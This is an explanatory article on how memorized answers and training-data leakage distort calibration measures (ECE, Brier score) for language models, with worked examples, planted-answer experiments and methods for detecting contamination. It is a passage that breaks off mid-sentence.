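# How memorized answers distort tests of AI calibration

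## What calibration is and why it is tested on known answers

Calibration is the match between the probabilities a forecaster states and how often the forecaster's claims prove true. If a calibrated forecaster gives each of many claims an 80% probability, about 80% of them prove true. Meteorologists developed several of the standard measures in the twentieth century to grade rain forecasts. Machine-learning researchers now apply them to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These models learn from very large collections of text to predict the next word.

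Language models make mistakes, and users often cannot tell which answers are wrong. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, treat calibrated confidence as the realistic goal. A model will sometimes be wrong, but it could at least give a reliable estimate of how likely that is. Checking these estimates requires questions with known answers. Unlike a weather forecaster, a model may have already seen those answers in the text it learned from, so a good result may reflect memory.

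### Scoring ten forecasts

A stated probability is a number from 0 to 1 attached to a claim that turns out either true or false. If a forecaster gives an 80% chance of rain and the day stays dry, the forecast may still have been sound, because one in five such days should stay dry. Judging a forecaster therefore requires a series of forecasts, such as the ten invented ones below.

| Day | Stated probability of rain | Outcome (1 = rain) | Squared difference |
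|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.64 |
| 6 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 7 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 8 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.81 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.81 |

Five forecasts gave a 20% chance of rain, and it rained on one of those five days, or 20%. The other five gave a 90% chance, and it rained on three of those days, or 60%. A reliability diagram plots the stated probability on the horizontal axis and the observed frequency on the vertical axis, so perfect calibration puts every point on the diagonal. Here (0.2, 0.2) lies on the diagonal, while (0.9, 0.6) lies well below it, which indicates overconfidence.

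Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number. The researcher sorts the forecasts into groups of similar probability, called bins, takes the gap between stated probability and observed frequency in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the size of its bin:

ECE = Σ (nₖ / N) × |oₖ − fₖ|

N is the number of forecasts, nₖ the number in bin k, fₖ their average stated probability and oₖ the observed frequency. The ten forecasts give 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15.

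The result depends on how the researcher draws the bins. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, a 2022 study from the AI company Anthropic, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues used ten bins with equal numbers of forecasts. Michael and colleagues used ten bins of equal width and an eleventh for forecasts of exactly 1. ECE also doesn't show whether a forecaster is overconfident or underconfident, so Michael and colleagues report average confidence minus accuracy beside it. Small bins are noisy. Even if a forecaster is perfectly calibrated at 90%, three or fewer out of five such forecasts will come true about one time in twelve.

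The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between the stated probability p and the outcome y, which is 1 or 0:

Brier score = (1 / N) × Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Lower scores are better. The last column of the table adds up to 2.45, so the score is 0.245. A forecaster with perfect foresight scores 0, and one who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25.

The score comes from the US Weather Bureau, where grading schemes had let forecasters improve their marks by hedging. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a measure that would encourage them to report only what they believed. If a forecaster believes the chance of rain is q and writes p, the expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which equals (p − q)² + q(1 − q). Lower scores are better, and this one is lowest when p equals q, so forecasters do best by reporting what they believe.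 The original version added the squared differences for rain and for no rain, so its scores ran from 0 to 2 and were double the modern ones. On that scale, ten real forecasts scored 0.19. It had rained on three of the ten days, so forecasting 30% every time would have scored 0.42.

Calibration alone does not make forecasts useful. It rained on four of the ten days in the table, so someone who forecast a 40% chance of rain every day, the base rate, would have an ECE of zero. Those forecasts would not help anyone tell rainy days from dry ones. Calibration also differs from accuracy. If any probability above 50% counts as a forecast of rain, the table's forecaster was right on seven days and the base-rate forecaster on six, so the more accurate forecaster was the worse calibrated. Kadavath and colleagues found no noticeable correlation between accuracy and calibration across the tasks of BIG-Bench,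 a large public collection of tests for language models.

The Brier score of the base-rate forecaster is 0.24, slightly better than the 0.245 of the forecaster who could tell wet days from dry ones. A split of the score that the meteorologist Allan Murphy published in 1973 explains the oddity:

Brier score = calibration − resolution + uncertainty

- calibration = Σ (nₖ / N) × (fₖ − oₖ)², the penalty for stating the wrong frequency
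- resolution = Σ (nₖ / N) × (oₖ − ō)², the credit for separating likely cases from unlikely ones
- uncertainty = ō(1 − ō), where ō is the overall frequency, here 0.4

The split is exact when all forecasts in a bin are equal. For the table it gives 0.045 − 0.040 + 0.240 = 0.245. Sorting the days lowered the forecaster's score by 0.040, and overconfidence raised it by 0.045. Forecasting 60% instead of 90% would have removed the overconfidence penalty and lowered the score to 0.20. Anyone with the record can make that kind of correction, but improving resolution requires knowledge of the weather. Brier had already warned that a good match between forecasts and frequencies does not determine how useful the forecasts are, since the most useful ones are near 0 and 1. Wilson, in *Verification of probability and ensemble forecasts*, uses the reliability diagram to assess this property, called sharpness,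 along with calibration and resolution.

### Getting a probability out of a language model

A weather forecaster writes down a probability, but a researcher testing a language model has to choose how to get one. There are three common ways.

A model's confidence can be measured from the probabilities it computes at each step for every possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Kadavath and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with lettered options and read off the probability of each letter. For open questions, they had the model write an answer, then asked it whether that answer was true and read off the probability of "True". Calibration depended on the question format, and became much worse when they replaced the last lettered option with "none of the above".

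Asking the model to state its confidence as a number is simpler and works with any chatbot. Michael and colleagues asked for a confidence between 0 and 1 on every option and rescaled the figures when they did not add up to 1. These numbers can be coarse. In one of their tests, models guessed a person's age at death and gave the chance that the guess was within a set number of years, and four of the six ordinary chat models gave only round figures.

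In the remaining method, repeated sampling, the researcher asks the model the same question many times and takes the share of answers that agree as its confidence. If 14 of 20 answers agree, the confidence is 70%. The researcher groups answers by meaning, so those that differ only in wording count as the same answer. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, discussed below, studies calibration in this sense.

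Different methods of measuring a model's confidence can disagree, even on the same question. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) cites earlier work in which stated confidence often differed from token probabilities. A calibration result therefore applies to a model and the particular method used to measure its confidence.

### The track-record argument

People score old answers because they want to know what to make of new ones. In Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), a post on a research organization's site, the writer gives a personal view: early work on skills such as forecasting would let AI systems start building a track record sooner, and that record could later help people judge how trustworthy the systems are. Spelled out, the reasoning runs like this:

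1. On past questions the model was calibrated: of the claims it gave 80%, about 80% proved true, and likewise at other levels.
2. The new question is of the same kind as the past ones.
3. So when the model gives the new claim 80%, a user can treat it as having roughly an 80% chance of being true.

Scoring a forecaster on known answers shows how well calibrated it was on those questions. Expecting the same calibration on open questions requires a further assumption, usually unstated, that the forecaster handles both kinds the same way. This is harmless for a weather forecaster, because yesterday's rain was as unknown when the forecast was issued as tomorrow's is now. Memory breaks the assumption for a language model. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) uses the example of whether a country will enter a recession by the last quarter of 2023. A model trained on later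 text may simply recall the reported outcome, while a model whose training text ends earlier has to reason. Many recalled answers can produce an excellent reliability diagram that is accurate for the tested questions, but it gives no evidence of how the model handles a question about next year, when there is no reported outcome to recall.

Other differences between old and new questions, such as difficulty, can also break the premise. Michael and colleagues found that models were overconfident on hard tests and underconfident on easy ones. When the models had to guess an age at death to within one year, they gave themselves a 34.2% chance on average, but the true chance was 9.6%. A careful user can partly allow for difficulty, since it often shows in the question. Memory is harder to allow for, because two questions may match in subject, wording and difficulty and differ only in whether the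 answer appeared in the training text.

The obvious remedy is to collect forecasts of events that have not happened yet, wait for the outcomes, and then score the forecasts. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) call this the gold standard in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*. The wait can last months or years, which is impractical for researchers who want to compare new models as they appear. They usually use questions whose answers already exist instead. These come from collections of exam and trivia questions or from backtests, where a model treats a past date as the present and forecasts events that have since resolved.

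Whether the model could have seen those answers in training depends first on its training cutoff, the date after which its training data contain nothing. In practice, the cutoff is less exact. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) states that the vast majority of GPT-4's initial training data ends in September 2021, and a footnote adds that a small amount is more recent. Contamination is the presence of test questions or their answers in the training data. The corresponding fault in a backtest is leakage, in which a forecast draws on information about the outcome that was not available on the date the forecast is supposed to be from.

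Leakage can happen even if the model has never seen the question. Zhang and Stadie describe how the events after the forecast date that settle the outcome also produce news reports, commentary and reference articles. If the training data include that text, the model can learn the outcome from it. Removing every copy of the test questions from the data would not prevent this.

### Early reports of well-calibrated models

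Language models' reputation for good calibration came from a few early reports that relied largely on public question sets. Kadavath and colleagues tested models with between 800 million and 52 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Their multiple-choice questions came from BIG-Bench, from MMLU, which covers 57 academic and professional subjects, and from a few smaller sets. Calibration improved with model size and when the prompt included some solved examples. The largest models came close to perfect calibration. The following year, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 was "highly calibrated" on part of MMLU before post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into a usable assistant. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) reported similar results on practice material for the US medical licensing exam. Answers to which GPT-4 assigned an average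 probability of 96% were right 93% of the time, compared with 55% for answers to which its predecessor, GPT-3.5, assigned similar probabilities.

To check whether GPT-4 had seen the test questions during training, OpenAI searched its training data for 50-character strings from them. About 0.6% of a sample of MMLU matched. When OpenAI removed matched questions from a range of professional and academic exams, GPT-4's scores mostly changed little, and rose about as often as they fell. This is reasonable evidence against wholesale memorization of those tests, but it is weaker than it looks because the search could miss reworded questions, ignored the answers, and was used to correct accuracy scores, not calibration. The same search also found that parts of BIG-Bench had been accidentally included in the training data, and OpenAI dropped that benchmark from its results.

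A more basic limit is that a question absent from the training data may still have an answer that appears there many times. Knowing that answer is not a problem in a test of knowledge, and a model whose confidence tracks how well it knows established facts is useful to people who ask about them. But, as Nel objects, a model may look calibrated simply because it has memorized facts with appropriate confidence, and that is weak evidence that its forecasts can be trusted.

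Later work found limits to the early results, some of them unrelated to memory. Post-training often damages calibration, as OpenAI showed for GPT-4 on the same MMLU questions. Kadavath and colleagues saw the same damage in models trained on human feedback, though a single adjustment that flattened the models' probabilities largely fixed this on three different tests. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compared three versions of one small model, Mistral-7B. The raw version and one trained further on example answers were fairly well calibrated, but the third, which was also trained on preferences between answers, was significantly miscalibrated. Even very small raw models were well calibrated in that study, so the benefit of size in the Anthropic study may depend on how one measures confidence. Michael and colleagues found an average confidence of 88% and an accuracy of 79%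 among eleven widely used models. Nel tested five models using only events that resolved after their stated cutoffs and found all five overconfident.

I don't think we can use the gap between the 2022 curves and Nel's results to measure the effect of memorization.

The earlier study read letter probabilities from raw models, while Nel asked post-trained models for a number. The questions also differed in subject and difficulty as well as date. To isolate the effect of memory, a comparison has to keep the model and the way of asking fixed and vary only the chance that the model has seen the answer.

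## How memorized answers distort a calibration score

### Remembered and new questions in one test

Suppose a model gives every answer a confidence of 80%. It is right on 99% of the questions whose answers it memorized in training and on 50% of the questions that are new to it. If memorized questions make up 61% of a test, its overall accuracy is 0.61 × 0.99 + 0.39 × 0.50 = 0.799. This nearly matches its stated confidence, so its ECE is almost zero, even though it is overconfident by 30 percentage points on the new questions.

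ECE misses this because it sorts answers only by stated confidence. All the answers land in one bin, where 19 points of underconfidence on the memorized questions offset 30 points of overconfidence on the new ones. The result depends on the mix:

| Share of test memorized | Right answers | Stated confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | +30 points |
| 30% | 65% | +15 points |
| 61% | 80% | 0 points |
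| 90% | 94% | −14 points |

In every row, the model answers half of the new questions correctly. Changing only the share of memorized questions moves the diagnosis from severe overconfidence to clear underconfidence. Copies of a public test can spread online as the test ages, so a newer model might fall in a lower row of this table without getting better at judging what it does not know.

The bottom row also shows how memorized answers can make a correction harmful. A developer who saw that result would conclude that the model was underconfident and raise its stated confidence from 80% to 94%. The test would then show perfect calibration, but overconfidence on new questions would grow from 30 points to 44.

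The Brier score is also misleading here. With 61% of the test memorized, it is 0.16, much better than the 0.25 from always forecasting 50%. On the new questions alone, it is 0.34, which is worse than always forecasting 50%.

A model that could tell the two kinds of question apart might give 99% confidence to the answers it remembers and 80% to the rest. The errors would fall in separate bins and no longer offset each other, but the memorized questions would still lower the average error. ECE would be 0.39 × 0.30 = 0.117, or 0.03 if 90% of the test were memorized. A careful reader of the reliability diagram could still spot the miscalibration at 80% if that bin held enough answers.

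### Partial memory

Memory need not be all or nothing. A model may have read the outcome of an election, or only a later article that makes one outcome look likely. Zhang and Stadie call the first case answer leakage and the second evidence leakage, and describe both with one formula:

forecast = (1 − w) × honest forecast + w × outcome

The honest forecast is the probability the model would give using only legitimate information. The outcome is 1 or 0, and the weight w, between 0 and 1, is how far memory moves the forecast from the honest one toward the outcome. At w = 0 the model remembers nothing useful, and at w = 1 it predicts the outcome with certainty.

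The effect on the Brier score takes two steps. Subtracting the outcome from both sides gives

forecast − outcome = (1 − w) × (honest forecast − outcome)

Squaring this gives (1 − w)² × b₀, where b₀ is the squared error of the honest forecast. Memory has therefore lowered the squared error by

b₀ − (1 − w)² × b₀ = b₀ × w(2 − w)

Take an honest forecast of 0.3 for an event that then happens, so that b₀ = 0.49:

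| w | Forecast | Squared error | Share of the full gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.49 | 0% |
| 0.3 | 0.51 | 0.24 | 51% |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.12 | 75% |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 100% |

Even a faint memory of the outcome can substantially distort a backtest scored by squared error. Moving a forecast halfway to the outcome yields three quarters of the gain from full memorization, because squaring penalizes large errors most, so the first half of the move reduces the penalty more than the second.

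The other factor, b₀, depends on how surprising the outcome was, so memory reduces the error little when the honest forecast was already nearly right. If the event in the example had not happened, the honest forecast of 0.3 would have had a squared error of 0.09, and w = 0.5 would have reduced the error by 0.07 instead of 0.37.

The formula is an assumption about how memory works. It fits any forecast between the one the model would make without remembering the answer and the actual outcome, but it doesn't cover misleading memories, such as an early report that named the wrong winner.

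Memorized answers can make a calibrated model look underconfident. For example, without memorized answers, a calibrated model might give 0.3 to each of 100 events, of which 30 happen. With w = 0.5, its forecast becomes 0.65 for the 30 events that happen and 0.15 for the 70 that do not. The reliability diagram then has points at (0.65, 1) and (0.15, 0) instead of a single point on the diagonal at (0.3, 0.3). Both forecasts are closer to 0.5 than the observed frequencies, which is how underconfidence appears on the diagram.

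ECE rises from 0 to 0.3 × 0.35 + 0.7 × 0.15 = 0.21, while the Brier score falls from 0.21 to 0.05. Murphy's split of the Brier score explains why the two measures move in opposite directions. Memory adds a calibration penalty of 0.05, but it also adds 0.21 of resolution because the forecasts now separate the events perfectly.

Real tests mix many honest forecasts and many strengths of memory, so the pattern is less stark. Zhang and Stadie measure it with the covariance between the forecast and the error (outcome minus forecast), which is zero for a calibrated forecaster. If the honest forecasts q are calibrated and the strength of memory w is the same for all questions, the covariance equals w(1 − w) times the average of q(1 − q). A positive value means that high forecasts are too low and low forecasts are too high. The value peaks at w = 0.5 and returns to zero at w = 1, because a model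 that remembers every outcome perfectly is perfectly calibrated.

All this assumes that the honest forecasts were calibrated. If the model was overconfident, the underconfidence that memory adds can hide it. Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions with 90% confidence and is right on 70% of them, so it is overconfident by 20 points. Suppose also that memory with w = 0.5 affects half of the questions. Where the model's honest answer was right, its confidence rises to 95%. Where it was wrong, its confidence in that answer drops from 90% to 45%, so it switches to the other answer with 55% confidence. On this half it is now always right, with an average confidence of 83%. Over the whole test, average confidence is 86.5% and accuracy is 85%, so the model appears overconfident by only 1.5 points. ECE would still be 0.15, down from 0.20, because it does not let errors in different bins offset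 each other.

Some real models are much more overconfident than such an example suggests. Zhang and Stadie recalibrated the model Qwen3.5 on 168 questions whose answers it could not have seen and that human forecasters had considered uncertain. They had to divide its log-odds, the logarithm of p / (1 − p), by about eight, which turns a stated 99% into 64%. Eight was the largest value their search allowed, so the model may be even more overconfident than this.

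### Planting answers in the training data

To test the formula, Zhang and Stadie added outcomes to a model's training data. They took two copies of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and trained both further on the same 95 million tokens of Wikipedia text. They mixed in news-style documents about questions from ForecastBench, a public collection of forecasting questions. They trained one copy on documents that stated the outcomes and the other on the same documents with the outcomes removed, so that both gained the same background knowledge but only the first was given the answers. A separate model checked that each question could be answered from the first version of the documents but not from the second.

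Zhang and Stadie left out questions that the original model already answered correctly with high confidence, where planted documents would have had little effect. They randomly assigned each of the remaining 988 questions to receive 0, 1, 4, 16 or 64 documents.

On questions with no documents, the twins' Brier scores differed by 0.003, within the noise. A single document lowered the score of the twin that read outcomes by about 0.01 relative to the other, 16 documents by about 0.04, and 64 documents by 0.063. Zhang and Stadie estimated w from how far the probabilities moved, and got 0.24, 0.23, 0.33 and 0.42 for the four doses. After 64 documents the typical forecast had moved less than halfway to the outcome, but by the formula a weight of 0.42 gives 66% of the full gain.

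The gain was largest where the outcome was surprising. Zhang and Stadie sorted the questions into five groups by the squared error of the twin without the answers. With 64 documents, the gain rose from 0.010 in the easiest group to 0.128 in the hardest. The formula's predictions fell within the margin of error in four of the five groups with 16 documents and in three with 64.

Its largest error was on the hardest questions, where it predicted too large a gain. The weight w that would explain the observed gain at 64 documents was about 0.5 in the three easiest groups of questions, 0.30 in the next group and 0.16 in the hardest. Memory therefore moved the forecast least on the questions where the honest forecast was most wrong, and correcting a score with a single average w would subtract too much on them.

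Some questions land in the hardest group because the comparison twin happened to do badly on them, so sorting by error exaggerates the gain there. Zhang and Stadie therefore sorted the questions again by how uncertain human forecasters had been beforehand. The steep rise disappeared: at 64 documents, the gains in the three groups, from least to most uncertain, were 0.068, 0.068 and 0.053. The formula still fitted the first two groups reasonably well but overshot in the third, where it predicted 0.127. The gains seem to be concentrated in questions with surprising outcomes, which a tester can identify only afterwards, rather than in questions that looked uncertain in advance.

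These figures are Brier scores. The relevant result for calibration itself is the covariance described above, which partial memory should make positive. Zhang and Stadie found it negative in both twins, with and without planted documents, because overconfidence outweighed the effect of memory. They then recalibrated each twin on questions without documents and subtracted one twin's covariance from the other's. The difference was +0.0069 on the questions with documents and not significantly different from zero on the rest. Memory had therefore produced some underconfidence, but a reliability diagram of the raw forecasts would not have shown it.

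The planted answers also changed forecasts on unrelated questions. Of the planted outcomes, 83% were "no", and the twin trained on them lowered its probability of "yes" by nine or ten points on all questions, including 543 later ones for which it was given no documents. "Yes" was the right answer to more than a third of those later questions, and the shift worsened the twin's Brier score on them by 0.028, even though training on old answers had improved its record. Zhang and Stadie suspect that having so many documents in one style exaggerated the effect, and that ordinary training data would cause a smaller one.

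The twins memorized answers during a short round of extra training. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) studied memorization during a model's original training. They trained models with 1 and 8 billion parameters from scratch on 100 or 500 billion tokens, after removing existing copies of several public tests from the data. For one version of each model, they then put the test questions back, randomly assigning each to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. The other version trained on the same data without the insertions. All the inserted text, which also included book passages and biographies, made up 0.016% of the 500-billion-token dataset.

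Zhang and Stadie reanalyzed the published accuracies of the larger model trained on the larger collection, averaged over four tests. One copy of a question raised accuracy by 1.1 percentage points, four copies by 7.5, 16 by 20.7, 64 by 38.0 and 256 by 40.3, so most of the increase came with the first 64 copies.

The effect of a given number of copies depends on the size of the training collection, the size of the model, and when the copies appear in training. Wei and colleagues found that the same number of copies left a weaker memory when the collection was larger, and that the larger model memorized from fewer copies. Texts inserted only in the first quarter of training were no longer memorized by the end, while texts inserted only in the last quarter were memorized better than texts spread evenly throughout. Commercial models have more parameters, which increases memorization, but they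 also train on far more text, which reduces it. The Hubble figures show that ordinary pretraining can produce large gains from memory, but not how large the gain is for any commercial model.

Hubble's published accuracies also don't show what happens to confidence. *Uncertainty Distillation* (Hager, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to addressing that question. It describes a method for teaching a model to label its answers with phrases such as "high confidence". The researchers decide what each label should mean by measuring how often the model is right on a set of questions it is not supposed to have seen. Developers can rarely guarantee that a model hasn't seen the questions, so the researchers also tested the method on FLAN-T5, a small model that had trained on them, and on a similar model that had not.

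Hager and colleagues scored confidence by the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong answer, so guessing gives 0.5. With confidence read from token probabilities, FLAN-T5 scored 0.892 and the other model 0.667. With the new labels, the other model scored higher, at 0.751, and FLAN-T5 slightly lower, at 0.873. The researchers think FLAN-T5's token probabilities were probably well calibrated already because it had trained on these examples.

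This is plausible, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of memory. The two models also differed in the rest of their training, and practice on a type of question can help a model even when it doesn't recall particular answers. Also, the measure captures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, which is closer to resolution than to calibration.

### LifeEval and the published life tables

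A model can also memorize the source a tester uses to compute the answers. This was the concern with LifeEval, the age-at-death test mentioned earlier. Michael and colleagues gave the models a person's sex and current age. They then used life tables published by the US Social Security Administration to compute the true chance that a guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the age at death. The questions were new, but the tables are public and probably in the training data of many models.

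Michael and colleagues examined the reasoning each model wrote with its answers to find out how much it had relied on the tables. They first searched all 8,261 responses for keywords that suggested knowledge of the tables. This flagged too many responses, three quarters of the total, because models often mention life expectancy in general terms. They then used another model, Claude Sonnet 4, to judge whether each response drew on specific values from the tables. It found strong evidence in 22% of the responses, weak evidence in 27%, and none in the remaining 4,188, about half. The share with strong evidence was zero for GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 3 and about 71% for DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

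Michael and colleagues then repeated the analysis on only the 4,188 responses. The table shows average confidence minus average score, in percentage points. Reasoning models are those whose developers market them as working through a problem before answering.

| Model | Type | All responses | Only responses with no evidence | Number left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 3 | chat | +26.8 | +27.0 | 731 |
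| Llama 3.1 70B | chat | +18.5 | +7.8 | 238 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | chat | +11.5 | +8.8 | 252 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | chat | +10.4 | +11.1 | 709 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | chat | +9.8 | +10.9 | 261 |
| GPT-4o | chat | +5.3 | +5.1 | 706 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | reasoning | +2.8 | +1.0 | 45 |
| GPT-o3 | reasoning | −0.1 | +3.6 | 36 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | reasoning | −0.4 | 0.0 | 35 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | reasoning | −1.4 | −1.6 | 692 |
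| Claude Sonnet 4 | reasoning | −4.2 | +0.9 | 483 |

All six chat models remained overconfident, and for most of them the amount of overconfidence barely changed. It fell sharply for Llama 3.1 70B, probably because the remaining questions were easier. The model's average score on the remaining responses was 66%, compared with 54% on the full test, and overconfidence shrinks as questions get easier.

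Michael and colleagues warn that the full results for the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-o3 may substantially reflect memorization. Their gaps stayed below four points after the removal, but only 35 to 45 responses remained for each model, so this is weak evidence either way. The result for Claude Sonnet 3.7 is more informative because 692 responses remained. Its gap was less than two points, so a model could be well calibrated on this test without visibly using the tables.

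The judge could assess only what a model had written down, so a model that used a remembered figure without quoting it would pass. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4, was also one of the eleven models tested, so it judged its own responses along with the others.

Michael and colleagues consider memorized answers even more likely in their other question sets, such as the science quiz SciQ. Nearly all the models were underconfident on SciQ. GPT-o3, for instance, was right on 98% of the questions with an average confidence of 83%. Either partial memory or easy questions would produce this pattern, and these results cannot separate the two explanations.

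### Whether memory justifies confidence

One might object that a model should be confident in an answer it remembers. Calibration does not depend on where the knowledge came from. If a model remembers who won an election, it should give that answer a probability of 99%, and it would be wrong to mark the model down for remembering.

When a model answers questions about past elections from memory, a good record on them is a reason to trust its confidence on other questions about past elections. But that record is evidence only about recall, so it doesn't show whether to trust the model's confidence on open questions, which have no answer to recall yet.

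The Hubble models give little support for the idea that good recall is a sign of wider ability. Wei and colleagues compared the models' accuracy on test questions that had not been inserted. Models that had memorized other questions from the same tests were mostly no better at these than models that had seen none. Accuracy on the unseen questions rose slightly on the trivia test PopQA and in some versions of HellaSwag, where a model chooses the most likely continuation of a text. It fell on WinoGrande, where a model chooses which of two words fits a gap in a sentence.

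Models sometimes failed even memorized questions when the format or wording changed. Wei and colleagues inserted some WinoGrande questions into the training data as completed sentences and others as multiple choice. When tested on a question in the other format, the models did worse than on questions they had never seen. Models trained on reworded MMLU questions could not answer the originals.

Results differed for facts about people, where models that had read many paraphrases of a short biography could answer new questions about its details. News events are probably closer to this case, since many articles report the same outcome in different words. A model that remembers an outcome may therefore answer a backtest question correctly however it is phrased, without being any better at forecasting other events.

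A mixed test does measure whether a model can tell memorized answers from guesses, which is useful. A model needs that ability to give 99% to what it has memorized and 50% to its guesses, and so be calibrated on both. But on an open question, the model must also judge whether the evidence supports 20%, 50% or 80%. Only the new questions test that judgment. They make up 39% of the total in the example at the start, and a tester can separate their results only by knowing which questions are new.

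## Detecting whether a model has seen an answer

Which checks a tester can use to tell remembered questions from new ones depends on whether they have access to the training data, the probabilities the model computes for each token, or only the text it writes. Researchers built most of these checks to detect whether a model has seen the questions in an exam-style test, but someone running a backtest needs to know whether the model has read the outcome, in any wording.

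### Searching the training data

The most direct check is to search the training data for runs of words or characters from a test question. If a run of a set length matches, the question counts as seen. OpenAI's search for 50-character strings worked this way. Outsiders can rarely do this because few developers publish their training data.

This search misses reworded copies of a question. *The Illusion of Reasoning* (Lan, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a mathematics test. Jack has a stack of six books 12 inches thick, with 80 pages to the inch, and the question asks how many pages each book has on average. In the reworded copy, Maria has a pile of tomes with a combined spine thickness of 12 inches. The numbers and the answer, 160, are the same, but the two versions share almost no sequences of words. The search would find no match, even though a model trained on Maria's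 question has seen the answer to Jack's. Comparing texts by meaning can catch such copies, but it still requires access to the training data.

A model may learn the answer to a forecasting question from text that doesn't resemble the question. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2025) uses the example of Kodak. On July 28, 2020, the company announced a $765 million government loan to make drug ingredients, and the next day its shares traded as much as 318% higher. Any article from the following months of news coverage could have taught a model that the shares rose on July 29, but a search for the wording of the question would not find those articles. A search for "Kodak" would flag every article about the company, including those that don't cover that day.

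### Reading token probabilities

Membership inference uses a model's token probabilities to estimate whether a given text was in its training data. A model tends to assign higher probabilities to text it has memorized, so the simplest score is the average log-probability of the tokens. A common variant, Min-K%, averages only the K% of tokens with the lowest probabilities. These are often names, dates and figures, which are hard to predict without having trained on the text.

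With K set to 20, the score for a ten-token sentence is the average natural logarithm of the probabilities of its two least likely tokens. If the model gives them probabilities of 0.01 and 0.04, the score is −3.9. If it has memorized the sentence and gives them 0.5 and 0.6, the score is −0.6. The text counts as seen if the score is above a chosen threshold.

No single threshold suits every model and every kind of text, so researchers usually report the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen seen text scores higher than a randomly chosen unseen one. Guessing gives 0.5. *MemGuard-Alpha* (Roy, Misra and colleagues, 2026) cites two discouraging results. Duan and colleagues found that membership inference performed close to chance on pretraining data. They attributed earlier successes to the seen texts being older than the unseen ones, so that a score could separate them by changes in language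 and subject matter. Das and colleagues then showed that methods that never queried the model did better than the best membership inference on nine published test collections. Anyone who treats text from before a model's cutoff as seen and later text as unseen risks the same mistake.

The Hubble models avoid this problem because their developers chose at random which test questions to insert. *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026) tried five membership scores on three of the inserted tests. The AUROC was between 0.52 and 0.56 for questions inserted once, between 0.66 and 0.79 for those inserted 16 times, and at least 0.97 for those inserted 64 or more times.

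Membership inference therefore works on text that appears many times in a model's training data. But 16 copies were enough to raise the Hubble models' accuracy substantially, and with that many copies, the scores still ranked an unseen question as more likely to have been seen than a seen one in roughly a fifth to a third of pairs. The scores also apply only to the text the tester supplies, so a low score for a forecasting question doesn't rule out that the training data included a news report of the outcome.

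### Comparing questions with altered copies

Other checks compare how a model handles a test question and an altered copy of it. The Data Contamination Quiz (Golchin and Surdeanu, 2023) is a multiple-choice test that needs only the model's outputs. The model has to pick out the original wording of a test item from among altered copies. If it does so more often than chance, it has probably seen the item. Zhang, Lin and Wan (2024) object in *PaCoST* that changing the order of the five options changes the result. A model that favors one position can appear to remember items it has never seen.

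PaCoST itself, an early method based on confidence, has a second model reword each question without changing the answer. The tester measures the model's confidence in its answer to each version as Kadavath and colleagues did for open questions, so the method needs token probabilities as well as outputs. If the model trained on the original questions, it should be more confident on them than on the reworded ones. The statistic is

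t = d̄ / (s / √n)

where d̄ is the average difference in confidence, s the standard deviation of the differences and n the number of questions. If a one-sided test gives p < 0.05, the benchmark counts as contaminated.

Zhang and colleagues tried this on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and Mistral models after training them on the answers to 1,000 questions from a newly released test. PaCoST flagged those questions in both models, with p below 0.001. It did not flag 400 questions left out of the training, or either set in the models before this training. They then applied it to ten open models and six public benchmarks. Of the 60 combinations, 24 gave significant results, whereas chance alone would produce about three.

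The method can assess a whole benchmark, but not single questions. It also assumes that a model recalls an answer less well when the question is reworded. A model that has read about an outcome in many differently worded news reports may be equally confident on the original and reworded questions, which would leave no difference to detect.

Lan and colleagues change the answer as well as the wording. In their altered copy of the book question, the stack is 15 inches thick, with 90 pages to the inch and five notebooks, so the answer is 270. A model that can do the arithmetic should do equally well on the original and the copy. If it can reason step by step, it usually does so even if it has memorized the original, because it can work out the new answer. The researchers therefore prevent step-by-step reasoning by beginning the model's response with words that announce the final answer or, if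 the model doesn't support this, by telling it to give only the answer.

The statistic is the gap in performance between the original questions and the altered copies. Performance can be measured by accuracy, by agreement with the answer the model gives after reasoning, or by the probability the model assigns to the correct answer. The first two require only the model's outputs. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, whose developers had disclosed that they trained it on part of the MATH benchmark, answered 49% of a sample of those questions correctly without reasoning. It answered 43% correctly when the questions were reworded and 31% when their numbers were changed as well. On GSM1K, a test published after the model was trained, it answered 23% of the original questions and 22% of the altered ones correctly.

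Instead of a yes-or-no rule, Lan and colleagues convert the p-value of the gap into a "contamination confidence" C:

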